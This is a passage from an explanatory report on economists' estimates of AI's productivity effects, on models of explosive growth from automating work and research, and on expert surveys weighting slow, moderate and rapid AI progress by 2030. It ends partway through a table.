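Slow adoption spreads the same total gain over more years. A technology that eventually raises productivity by 6% adds 0.6 percentage points a year if full adoption takes ten years, but only 0.2 if it takes thirty. Respondents to the survey by Karger and colleagues also cited slow adoption as a reason to expect growth to stay near its recent trend.

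Electricity is the usual example of a technology that was slow to raise productivity, taking about thirty years according to Aghion and Bunel. Early factories had one central shaft that drove all the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beside it. The first factories to use a dynamo kept the shaft and the layout. In the 1910s, wiring and small motors let each machine run on its own. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line.

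This lag's implications for AI are unclear because they depend on the starting date. Aghion and Bunel count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that the gains should arrive within a few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s.

Arnon compares generative AI with personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. Ten years after each of these reached the mass market, 40% to 50% of workers were using it. Generative AI is spreading somewhat faster, with 26.4% of American workers using it at work by late 2024. But Filippucci and colleagues report that official statistics from about that time showed only 5% to 15% of firms using AI. A survey of workers counts an employee who sometimes drafts an email with a chatbot, even though a survey of firms might not count the employer if it has not changed how it operates.

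Once everyone has adopted a technology, its boost to growth ends. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which permanently raised output per hour but did not permanently raise its growth rate. In Arnon's projection, AI's boost to TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.18 in 2030, peaks at about 0.2 in 2032, and falls to about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s.

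The major technologies of the past didn't bring explosive growth, even at their peak. Aghion and Bunel calculate that annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points during Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. An AI boom of either size would also raise growth only modestly.

### Baumol's cost disease

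Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes. When one part of the economy improves a lot and the rest doesn't, its output becomes cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Further improvements there then matter less, and growth depends increasingly on the work that hasn't improved. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

A hypothetical economy spends half its income on office services and half on personal care. AI makes office work more productive, but not care work. Workers can move freely between the two sectors. The elasticity of substitution between the two services is 0.5, so cheaper legal advice is a poor substitute for nursing.

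| Productivity of office work | Total output | Total output if spending shares stayed at 50% | Share of spending on office services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.4 | 41% |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 10 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | Unlimited | 0% |

Even if office services became free, output could only quadruple, because the economy would still need people to provide care. This cap is a strong argument against unlimited growth from AI that can do only some kinds of work, but it explains little of why the ten-year estimates are low. If office work became 30% more productive, the typical gain per task in those estimates, output would rise by 13.5%, compared with 14.0% without that cap.

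Filippucci and colleagues similarly find, from their 65 industries, that the Baumol effect is small as long as either demand rises enough when prices fall or workers and capital can move between industries. In their supplemental appendix, they explain that the effect would be worse if workers couldn't move, because the improving industries would produce more than people wanted, and their prices and share of spending would fall even further. The effect reverses if the elasticity is above one, because people spend a larger share of their income on whatever becomes cheaper.

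In Arnon's projection, the shift goes in the opposite direction. The industries most exposed to AI already have faster productivity growth than the rest and take up a growing share of the economy, which together produce the lasting 0.04 points. The two groups disagree about whether shifts between industries will help or hinder growth, but in both cases the effect over ten years is small.

### Do the estimates assume that AI stops improving?

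The main objection to these estimates is that they describe the AI of 2023. The exposure ratings date from that year, and the evidence on savings is no newer. Filippucci and colleagues list seven experiments on how much AI helps workers, and all of them had ended by December 2023. The customer-service experiment tested a tool from 2020–21.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed gain per task. It keeps Acemoglu's exposed share of 19.9% and a labour share of 57%, but extrapolates the gain per task as models improve, to an average of 175% over the next ten years. This gives productivity growth of about 20% over the decade, some thirty times Acemoglu's estimate.

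Better models account for only part of that difference. The calculation leaves out the profitable share, and restoring Acemoglu's 23% would cut the result to 4.6%. It also uses a gain in output where Acemoglu's formula uses a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for each task, so the saving is 64%. With both corrections, the formula gives 1.7%, which is still more than double Acemoglu's figure but well within the range of the other estimates.

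The usual reply to the objection is that the estimates cover only ten years, which is too short for AI to transform most workplaces. Some also allow for progress. Arnon raises the labour saving from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and the OECD's faster scenarios include extra software built on top of the 2023 models. The reply is convincing about adoption, since firms do take years to reorganise, but much less convincing about what AI can do. METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete went from minutes to hours in the first two years of the decade that Acemoglu's estimate covers.

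Of the inputs to these estimates, the share of tasks exposed to AI and the saving per task are probably the most out of date, because newer models can do longer and harder work. The share of exposed tasks where using AI is profitable should rise as computing gets cheaper, though the most capable systems may also use more of it. Newer models are not a direct reason to revise labour's share of costs. Adoption has grown quickly, but the surveys differ too much to give a single new figure.

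Productivity statistics can't yet show whether the modest estimates are right. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* reports solid recent gains in US labour productivity but only modest growth in TFP, the quantity these estimates predict. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), finds that AI is already materially affecting the official figures. It attributes half of the 2% average growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2024 to software products and software research. But much of that software was not AI, and most of the period came before ChatGPT. Arnon projects an effect of 0.01 points for 2025, which would be far too small to detect. Korinek and colleagues point out that the muted effects on jobs so far could mean either that AI's impact will stay modest or that a much larger change has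 only just begun.

### What a low estimate says about explosive growth

Each of these estimates is the result of a formula for one set of inputs, and none comes with a probability. Aghion and Bunel's range of 0.07 to 1.24 points comes from combining all their lowest inputs and then all their highest, so it doesn't mean they think the true figure has, say, a 90% chance of falling inside it. They call 0.68 points their median estimate, but it too comes from one chosen combination of inputs.

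The formula also can't produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. Even if AI could do every task, was always worth its cost and eliminated labour costs entirely, the formula with Acemoglu's labour share would give a TFP gain of 53.5% over ten years, or about 4.4% a year. Hulten's theorem isn't reliable for a change that large, but the calculation shows that the method rules out growth of 30% a year. The formula counts a one-time saving in the work people do today and leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up research or build more of the machines that replace workers.

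An economist can therefore publish a low estimate and still take explosive growth seriously. Ruth's median, for example, was 2%, with a one-in-five chance of explosive growth. Aghion and Bunel say their figures exclude the automation of research, which they expect would permanently raise growth by an amount that is hard to quantify.

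## How growth could become explosive, and the odds given to it

A shortage of workers limits economic growth. A bakery that earns more can buy more ovens, but it can hire more bakers only by taking them from other businesses, and extra ovens soon add nothing without more bakers. Economists who model explosive growth suppose that machines could do the workers' jobs as well. The economy could then use its output to build more machines, which would produce more output. If machines could also do research, the economy could use its output to develop new ideas too, and each idea would make every machine more productive.

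Growing populations may once have sped up growth the way machines do in these models. For most of history, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Ord (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026) recounts the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population. This stopped around 1900, when birth rates no longer rose with income. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could restart the process, with machines taking the place of extra people. Erdil and Besiroglu also note that economists still dispute the reliability of data on the distant past.

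### When machines replace workers

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, begin with an economy in which machines and people can do exactly the same work:

Y = A × K + B × L

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. A and B are the yearly output of one machine and one worker. The stock of machines grows with output but the number of workers doesn't, so the workers' part of output soon becomes negligible. From then on, growth is approximately

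growth of output = g + s × A − d

where g is the yearly improvement in the machines, s is the share of output that people invest and d is the share of machines that wear out each year.

Suppose that each year a machine produces half its own value, people invest 40% of output, and 5% of machines wear out. If the machines never improve, the economy grows at a constant 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15% a year. If they improve by 2% a year, growth starts at 17% and keeps rising. After 35 years each machine produces twice as much, and growth reaches 37%.

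In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) use the term "Type I" explosion for growth that accelerates without limit while output remains finite at every date.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how cheap an artificial worker would have to be for growth to exceed 30% a year, even if technology stood still. In their model, the cost of the computing power and electricity needed to match one average American worker must be below

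$150,000 × s^(10/7)

They put the actual cost at about $15,000, using 2023 hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. At that cost, the economy would need to invest only about 20% of its output, a common rate in rich countries. At $60,000, it would need to invest 53%. The cost estimate assumes software that uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does, and it is much less certain than the formula.

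### When machines replace researchers

A new recipe differs from a new oven because every bakery can use it at once. Economists often describe the production of ideas with this equation:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the productivity of the whole economy, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when there are more researchers. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find once people have found the easy ones.

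Each time productivity doubles, research effort must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to keep growth constant. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that λ/β is about one third, which means research effort must rise about eightfold. If the number of human researchers stopped growing, productivity growth would fade.

Machines could supply the extra effort, since a richer economy can afford more of them. How many more it can afford depends on how much of ordinary production machines have also taken over. The next table assumes a constant population, machines that can do all research, and Bloom's estimate. In its last three rows, the elasticity of substitution in production is one, so the economy can work around scarce labour fairly easily.

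| Role of machines in production | Rise in research effort when productivity doubles | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Labour remains the bottleneck | 2 times | Slows |
| Machines do half the work | 4 times | Slows |
| Machines do two thirds | 8 times | Stays constant |
| Machines do four fifths | 32 times | Hyperbolic |

In general, growth becomes hyperbolic when λ ÷ (1 − α) exceeds β, where α is the machines' share of production. Erdil and Besiroglu use slightly different figures and put the threshold for α at 68%. Machines account for roughly a third of income today, so automating research alone would not be enough to make growth hyperbolic.

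In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, the total never exceeds 20 years, however many doublings there are. Mathematically, output becomes infinite in year 20. Economists call that date a singularity, and Aghion and colleagues call growth that becomes infinite in a finite time a "Type II" explosion.

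Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real economy to reach the singularity. Modellers use hyperbolic growth to describe a period of acceleration that some limit eventually ends. One such limit is the time each round of improvement takes. If designing, building and installing better machines always takes at least a year, output can't become infinite in finite time, however large each improvement is. Ord also shows that growth can accelerate forever without a singularity, as it does in a Type I explosion.

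Aghion and colleagues derived a singularity from the automation of research alone, with people still doing all the other work. Their result holds only if constant growth needs less than a doubling of research effort each time productivity doubles. Bloom later estimated that it needs an eightfold rise, far above that limit. With Bloom's figure and population growth of 1% a year, Trammell and Korinek's equation implies that automating all research, but not production, would raise long-run productivity growth only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

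A large temporary surge is still possible. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, again assuming software as efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total capacity of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace the number of virtual researchers would rise eightfold in two and a half years.

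### Automating AI research first

Bloom's one third is an economy-wide average, and research has had a much larger effect on some technologies. In semiconductors, Trammell and Korinek put λ/β at about 5, so doubling the efficiency of chips has required only about 15% more research effort. For AI software, the ratio also seems to be above one. They caution that both estimates leave out what these industries learned from other fields.

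*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors. Better AI software speeds up research on chips, for example, and better chips run more AI researchers. This technological loop operates alongside an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

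In one of their simulations, AI does all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. This shows that a little automation elsewhere can matter a great deal if software research is fully automated. The forecast is conditional on AI being able to do that research, and the six years start only then.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is less sure that even AI research would accelerate by itself. Tadepalli models a "software-driven intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any more chips or human researchers. This requires AI to take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough, and the same chips to support rapidly growing amounts of AI research. The second condition requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double the amount of AI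 research the chips can do. Tadepalli's best estimate is that each doubling multiplies that amount by 2.1, which is only just enough, and the uncertainty range extends well below two.

The explosion in AI progress occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI progress may take years to affect GDP, and the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, so the 49% is not a probability of explosive economic growth.

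### Tasks that machines cannot do

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that the tasks machines can't yet do, which they call "weak links", will hold back growth for a long time. They use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, lower than the 0.5 in Korinek and Suh's model. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from research, where computers can invert matrices at great speed but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

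In their model, even unlimited productivity in some tasks raises GDP only modestly. If AI did all the work of today's software industry, which is about 2% of GDP, at no cost and in unlimited amounts, GDP would rise by less than 2%. If it did the same for all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by less than a fifth.

These calculations hold the output of every other task constant, so the accountants and programmers who lose their jobs do no other work. If all the workers and equipment that AI released could move to the remaining tasks, the same elasticity would give a much larger, but still one-time, gain of about 78% for cognitive work.

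The rate of GDP growth then depends on how long the change takes. In the earlier example of office services and personal care, output quadrupled when office work, half of the economy, became free. It would have only doubled if the displaced workers had not moved into care. The table shows the average growth that automation alone would produce.

| Time taken for office work to become free | Workers move to other tasks | Workers do not move |
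|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 14.9% a year | 7.2% a year |
| 25 years | 5.7% a year | 2.8% a year |
| 50 years | 2.8% a year | 1.4% a year |

The same technology could therefore produce growth close to that in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, or growth that would not seem unusual. A fourfold rise would have to happen in just over five years to bring growth above 30% a year. Growth would then fall back unless machines also took over the remaining tasks.

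Adding the usual 2% growth to these figures would be misleading, because past growth also came largely from automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of their TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. In that scenario, machines would still have improved at the tasks they already did.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, including the loop between output and ideas. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across American business, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. With the model's 1% population growth, GDP would grow by about 3.5% a year, still within the incremental range. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, income per person grows by 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. Income per person then becomes infinite before 2060 unless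 some essential tasks always need people.

The faster simulation already overstates growth. It starts in 2020 with income per person growing at 4.2% a year, but total US GDP grew by only 2.4% a year over the next five years. Jones and Tonetti treat their two simulations as extremes and expect actual growth to fall between them.

Their historical evidence also has a weakness. They measured automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers implied, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people across American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

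### Will any tasks always need people?

With an elasticity below one, growth can stay explosive only if machines take over every essential task, or at least keep taking over more of those that remain. Jones and Tonetti cite calming a confused dementia patient at night and running a kindergarten class as work that people will probably do for decades. If even 5% of tasks always needed people, output could rise a great deal, but growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at those tasks.

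Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a remainder of human work can last, because they regard human abilities as finite, an assumption also made in Korinek's AGI scenarios. Rising wages would also make even expensive machines worth buying. These arguments support the view that full automation will eventually come unless society reserves some jobs for people, but they give little indication of when.

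The dispute over whether automation will ever be complete matters less for the next few decades than it might seem. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the paths with full and incomplete automation are indistinguishable for 75 years, though in their faster one the paths diverge within a few decades. For a forecast of 2050, how quickly machines take over the next tasks matters more than whether they ever take over the last one. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

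Several other things could slow growth even if machines could do all the work:

- Governments might restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could prevent explosive growth, but that it would generally take lasting cooperation between countries, each of which would gain by breaking ranks.
- Research may need information that only real use provides. A million virtual engineers can't learn how a bridge ages without waiting for it to age. Trammell and Korinek say that progress might then depend on the size of the economy instead of the number of virtual researchers.
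- Companies might lose their reason to invest in new ideas. An inventor who expects a better product to replace hers within a month has little hope of recovering her costs.
- Land and minerals are limited. But natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and Trammell and Korinek calculate that with a share of that size, full automation could still raise long-run growth more than tenfold.

### The odds in print

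Few economists who build these models attach probabilities to them, and Trammell and Korinek expressly decline to. The next table gives the best-known judgements. Erdil and Besiroglu report the first, and the last two come from Clancy's *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, which introduces the debate in Asterisk.

| Forecaster | Outcome | Date | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
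| Davidson (2021) | World output grows by more than 30% in a year | This century | AI becomes sufficiently advanced | 30% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) | Widespread automation, then world output more than 30% above its earlier peak within a year | By 2100 | None | About 50% |
| Clancy | Growth of 20% a year or more | None given | Sufficiently advanced AI | "Pretty unlikely" |
| Besiroglu, in the debate | Growth of 20% a year or more | None given | AI can do every kind of human mental work | "Pretty likely" |

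Davidson's row gives a 30% chance of growth above 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds that widespread automation will both arrive and lead to explosive growth. They warn against placing much confidence in this estimate because it applies growth models to conditions in which nobody has tested them.

Clancy's "pretty unlikely" is harder to turn into a number, since it could mean a probability of 5% or 25%. Clancy also thinks advanced AI would probably make growth somewhat faster, so a good deal of the probability could fall on growth rates between the incremental range and 20%.

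Two people who agree about the technology can still make different forecasts if they use different thresholds. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect full automation to let growth rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, which they put at 20% to 30% a year. Someone certain of that result would think growth likely to pass Clancy's threshold but unlikely to pass Davidson's. The economist Robin Hanson used similar reasoning in 2001 but assumed that computing capacity improved by about 40% a year, which would pass both thresholds.

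Since 2025, the models have changed more than the published odds have. Potlogea and Ho reported in 2025 that a model from the research group Epoch AI produced surges in growth more easily than they had expected. The same year, the Dwarkesh Podcast described Erdil and Besiroglu as convinced that explosive growth would come, with timelines of 2045 or later. That sounds more confident than even odds, but it included no new probability. By then they had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they had a financial interest in the idea.

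### From a conditional probability to a comparable one

Davidson's 30% assumes that advanced AI arrives. To find the overall probability of explosive growth, a forecaster has to multiply it by the chance of that happening:

P(explosive growth) = P(advanced AI) × P(explosive growth if advanced AI arrives)

Strictly, the forecaster should add the probability of explosive growth without advanced AI, but few people would put that much above zero.

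Suppose Ruth accepts Davidson's 30% and gives sufficiently advanced AI this century an 80% chance. Her overall probability of explosive growth is 80% × 30%, or 24%. Omar also accepts the 30% but gives advanced AI only a 40% chance, so his overall probability is 12%.

Erdil and Besiroglu's 50% already includes the chance that automation never arrives, so it should not also be multiplied by the probability of automation. If they shared Ruth's 80% for widespread automation, their 50% would imply a 62.5% chance of explosive growth once automation arrived. They would then be much further from Davidson than 50% against 30% suggests, because the like-for-like comparison is 62.5% with 30% if automation arrives, or 50% with 24% overall.

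Surveys of economists often ask for the probability of a capability scenario. If the scenario describes AI of the same ability as the formula does, the answer is an estimate of P(advanced AI). It is not directly comparable to Davidson's 30%, which is the probability of explosive growth given such AI. A respondent who gives very capable AI a 20% chance and accepts Davidson's 30% would arrive at a 6% chance of explosive growth. That 6% can be compared with the probability the respondent gives directly to growth above 30% a year.

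The dates also have to match. Ruth's 24% is for the whole century, but she might give advanced AI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2045 and, if an explosion followed, a 50% chance that it would begin by 2050. Her probability of explosive growth by 2050 would then be 40% × 30% × 50%, or 6%, without any change in her view of what advanced AI would eventually do.

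## How economists divided their probability between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

Karger and colleagues asked economists how likely AI was to reach each of three levels of ability by the end of 2030. On average, the economists gave 39% to "slow" progress, 47% to "moderate" progress and 14% to "rapid" progress, in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work.

### Who took part

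The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project with economists from several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The final sample, collected between October 2025 and February 2026, consisted of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked for AI companies and 25 studied AI policy at think tanks and similar organisations.

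Respondents took about eight hours on average to finish. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours, and superforecasters $60 an hour. Members of the public received a flat $30 or $40. The best written explanations also won prizes.

Respondents counted as economists if they had a PhD in economics or a related field and worked as an economist for an organisation based in an OECD country. They also needed either a minimum number of citations (300 for most) or a post at one of the world's top 100 economics institutions. Karger and colleagues looked for candidates in publication databases, among speakers at events on the economics of AI, and on the staff lists of those institutions. They hoped to recruit 50 economists who study AI, 50 who study growth and technology, and 50 well-known names such as Nobel laureates. They ended up with 24, 43 and 2 respectively, so the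 results mostly reflect the views of specialists in growth and technology.

The economists who answered were less experienced and more often based in Europe than those invited. About 60% worked in Europe, compared with 41% of the full list, and 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57%. To correct for this, the researchers gave extra weight to experienced economists and to those in North America until the sample matched the full list on both counts. The economist with the largest weight counts for about 6% of the group's result, 13 times as much as the one with the smallest. The weighting made little difference to the scenario probabilities. The median for slow progress is 38.3% in the main results and 39.9% in a comparison that apparently omits the weights.

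Respondents also forecast growth and other outcomes, both unconditionally and under each of the three scenarios. The researchers wrote to people whose answers seemed inconsistent and let them revise. If someone's unconditional forecast for an outcome still lay outside the range of their three conditional forecasts, the researchers dropped that person's forecasts for that outcome. The growth results therefore include slightly fewer economists than the scenario weights.

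### The three scenarios

Each scenario describes the abilities of AI systems at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Does almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform it |
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems | Runs laboratories with human assistants and makes rapid but not revolutionary advances | Compresses years of research into days, weeks or months |
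| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Business | Resolves most customer complaints | Replaces nearly all customer-service staff and manages projects lasting several days | Runs a publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing too |
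| Cars | Cannot yet drive themselves everywhere | Drive anywhere a person can | Drive off-road too and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

The markers describe what AI can do at roughly a professional's cost and reliability, not how widely it is used. If a job would take eight hours for a programmer who earns $60 an hour, AI has to do it for no more than $480 of computing. Read literally, the limit covers only computing, so a household robot could count even if its body cost $1 million.

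Respondents imagined a panel of AI experts, economists and policy specialists meeting at the end of 2030 to pick the scenario that best matched the world. They gave the probability that each scenario would receive the most votes. Because the panel has to pick one of the three, the slow scenario also covers any progress slower than it describes, including a complete halt. The rapid scenario can win even if AI misses several of its markers, as long as the panel thinks it is a closer match than the moderate one.

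Progress can also be uneven. Survey respondents answered a quiz question about METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete, which rose from a little over two hours in August 2025 to about 12 hours by February 2026. AI had arguably passed the slow scenario's software marker before the survey closed, although freelance work is probably messier than METR's tests. Respondents who still thought slow progress was likely may have expected robots or scientific research to lag behind.

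The question also included predictions that 361 experts had made in June 2025 about how such a panel would vote. On average, they expected 29.8% to choose slow progress, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. These numbers may have influenced the answers, but they are shares of the vote, not probabilities. A respondent who was certain of that split would give moderate progress a probability of 100%, because it would get the most votes.

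An expected share of votes is easy to mistake for a probability. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute first reported a similar result, an expected 23% of votes for rapid progress, as a probability, and changed the wording after a critic objected. The economists' 14% is therefore not evidence that experts became more sceptical after the summer of 2025.

### The weights

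The table gives each group's average probabilities.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Moderate or rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 61% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 55% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 59% |

Economists and AI experts gave almost the same answers, even though about half of the AI experts work for companies that build or apply the technology. Superforecasters were the most sceptical, and the public gave rapid progress the most weight.

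Individual economists differed from one another far more than the groups did.

| Scenario | Lowest quarter of economists gave at most | Median | Highest quarter gave at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 16.8% | 38.3% | 60.0% |
| Moderate | 31.5% | 50.0% | 64.5% |
| Rapid | 6.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% |

A quarter of economists gave rapid progress at most a 1 in 15 chance, while another quarter gave it at least a 1 in 5 chance. Their estimates for slow progress were even more percentage points apart. AI experts disagreed about as much on slow progress, with a quarter giving it a 16.5% chance or less and another quarter giving it 60% or more.

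The average for rapid progress is higher than the median because some economists gave it much more than 10%. The average better measures how the group as a whole divides its probability, and the three averages add to 100%. The median is closer to a typical economist's view, but the three medians come from different people and need not add to 100%; here they add to 98.3%.

These figures are probabilities of different rates of AI progress, not of incremental economic growth. If only the slow scenario led to incremental growth, economists would be giving that growth a probability of about 39%. If the moderate scenario did too, the probability would be 86%. The probability therefore depends mostly on how fast they expect the economy to grow under moderate progress.

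### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a fixed group of experts every month. Between 9 February and 2 March 2026, the institute gave them a shortened version of the economists' survey. Karger and colleagues compared the two sets of answers. In each cell of the table, the first number is the median in their own survey and the second is the median in LEAP.

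| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39.9% → 25% | 50% → 50% | 10% → 20% |
| AI experts | 30% → 20% | 50% → 55% | 15% → 23% |
| Superforecasters | 40.5% → 26% | 46% → 54% | 10% → 15% |
| General public | 30% → 28% | 45% → 49% | 19% → 20% |

LEAP's 54 economists gave rapid progress twice as much probability as the economists in the main survey did. They also agreed more about slow progress. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 15% to 40%, compared with 17% to 60% in the main survey.

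One possible explanation is that LEAP asked different people. Its economists specialise in AI, but only about a third of those in the main survey do. Economists who follow AI closely may notice progress sooner, or they may have chosen the subject because they already expected a lot from it. LEAP's members had also been answering questions about AI for months. But knowing more about AI doesn't always mean expecting rapid progress, since LEAP's 51 computer scientists gave rapid progress a median probability of only 15%, less than its economists did.

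The other explanation is timing. Some people answered the main survey in October 2025, four months before LEAP asked its questions, although others answered in the same month as LEAP. METR's estimate of the longest software tasks AI could complete rose about fivefold between August and February, so there was a lot of news that could have changed people's answers.

The superforecasters' answers suggest that the date mattered. Both surveys recruited them for their record of accuracy, so a change in the type of person is less likely to explain the difference in their answers. Their median for slow progress was 14.5 points lower in LEAP, almost the same as the economists' 14.9, and their median for rapid progress was 5 points higher, half the economists' 10. If the later date affected both groups equally, it would account for nearly all the economists' difference on slow progress and about half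 on rapid progress. The choice of economists would account for the rest. This split is rough because the samples are small and people like round numbers, so the median can double if a few economists answer 20% instead of 10%.

Better evidence comes from people who answered the same question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a LEAP survey wave, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI would affect society by 2040. The answer scale put credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who took part both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The public's scenario weights also differed least between the two surveys.

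Informed forecasters seem to have raised their expectations, but not by much. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered it by more than one level. The later date probably explains a good part of the difference between the surveys. LEAP is the better guide to what economists who study AI thought in early 2026, but it is less reliable for economists in general.

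### The latest weights

LEAP's weights from February and March 2026 appear to be the most recent. In the April–May wave, panelists forecast when rapid progress would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describe the next two waves, which mainly used the scenarios as conditions for forecasting other outcomes. For example, between 16 June and 7 July, panelists forecast American life expectancy assuming either slow or rapid progress.

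Economists' current median probabilities are 25% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid. For all 231 experts in LEAP, including the economists, the medians are 23.7%, 50.2% and 20%.

Other LEAP answers suggest that panelists don't take the scenario descriptions literally. In the April–May wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

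Yet two months earlier, LEAP's experts had given the same 20% to rapid progress by 2030, nine years sooner. The rapid scenario is about as demanding as AGI in most respects, and it also requires excellent robots. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the rapid scenario only has to match the outcome better than the other two scenarios do. Much of the 20% probably covers outcomes in which AI falls well short of running companies and writing prize-winning novels. If so, the experts' probability for the full rapid scenario is below 20%.

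The moderate scenario has a similar problem. In the same April–May wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2030. But LEAP's experts had given roughly 70% to moderate or rapid progress, and in both scenarios AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days.

These software forecasts appear to have been too cautious. When the April–May wave opened, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took people about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the expected increase had already happened.

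Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. If LEAP asked its panelists again today, they would probably give slow progress less than a 25% chance, unless they decided that household robots and self-driving cars mattered more than software.

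## The growth economists expect in each scenario, and what is left for the extreme tail

On average, economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance, yet the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year up to 2030, about the same as over the previous five years. Karger and colleagues asked about growth in two periods, 2025–29 and 2045–49. Respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for their unconditional growth forecast and their forecast under rapid progress, but only a 50th percentile under slow and moderate progress. The table shows the median economist's answer to each question.

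| AI progress by 2030 | 2025–29: 10th | 50th | 90th | 2045–49: 10th | 50th | 90th |
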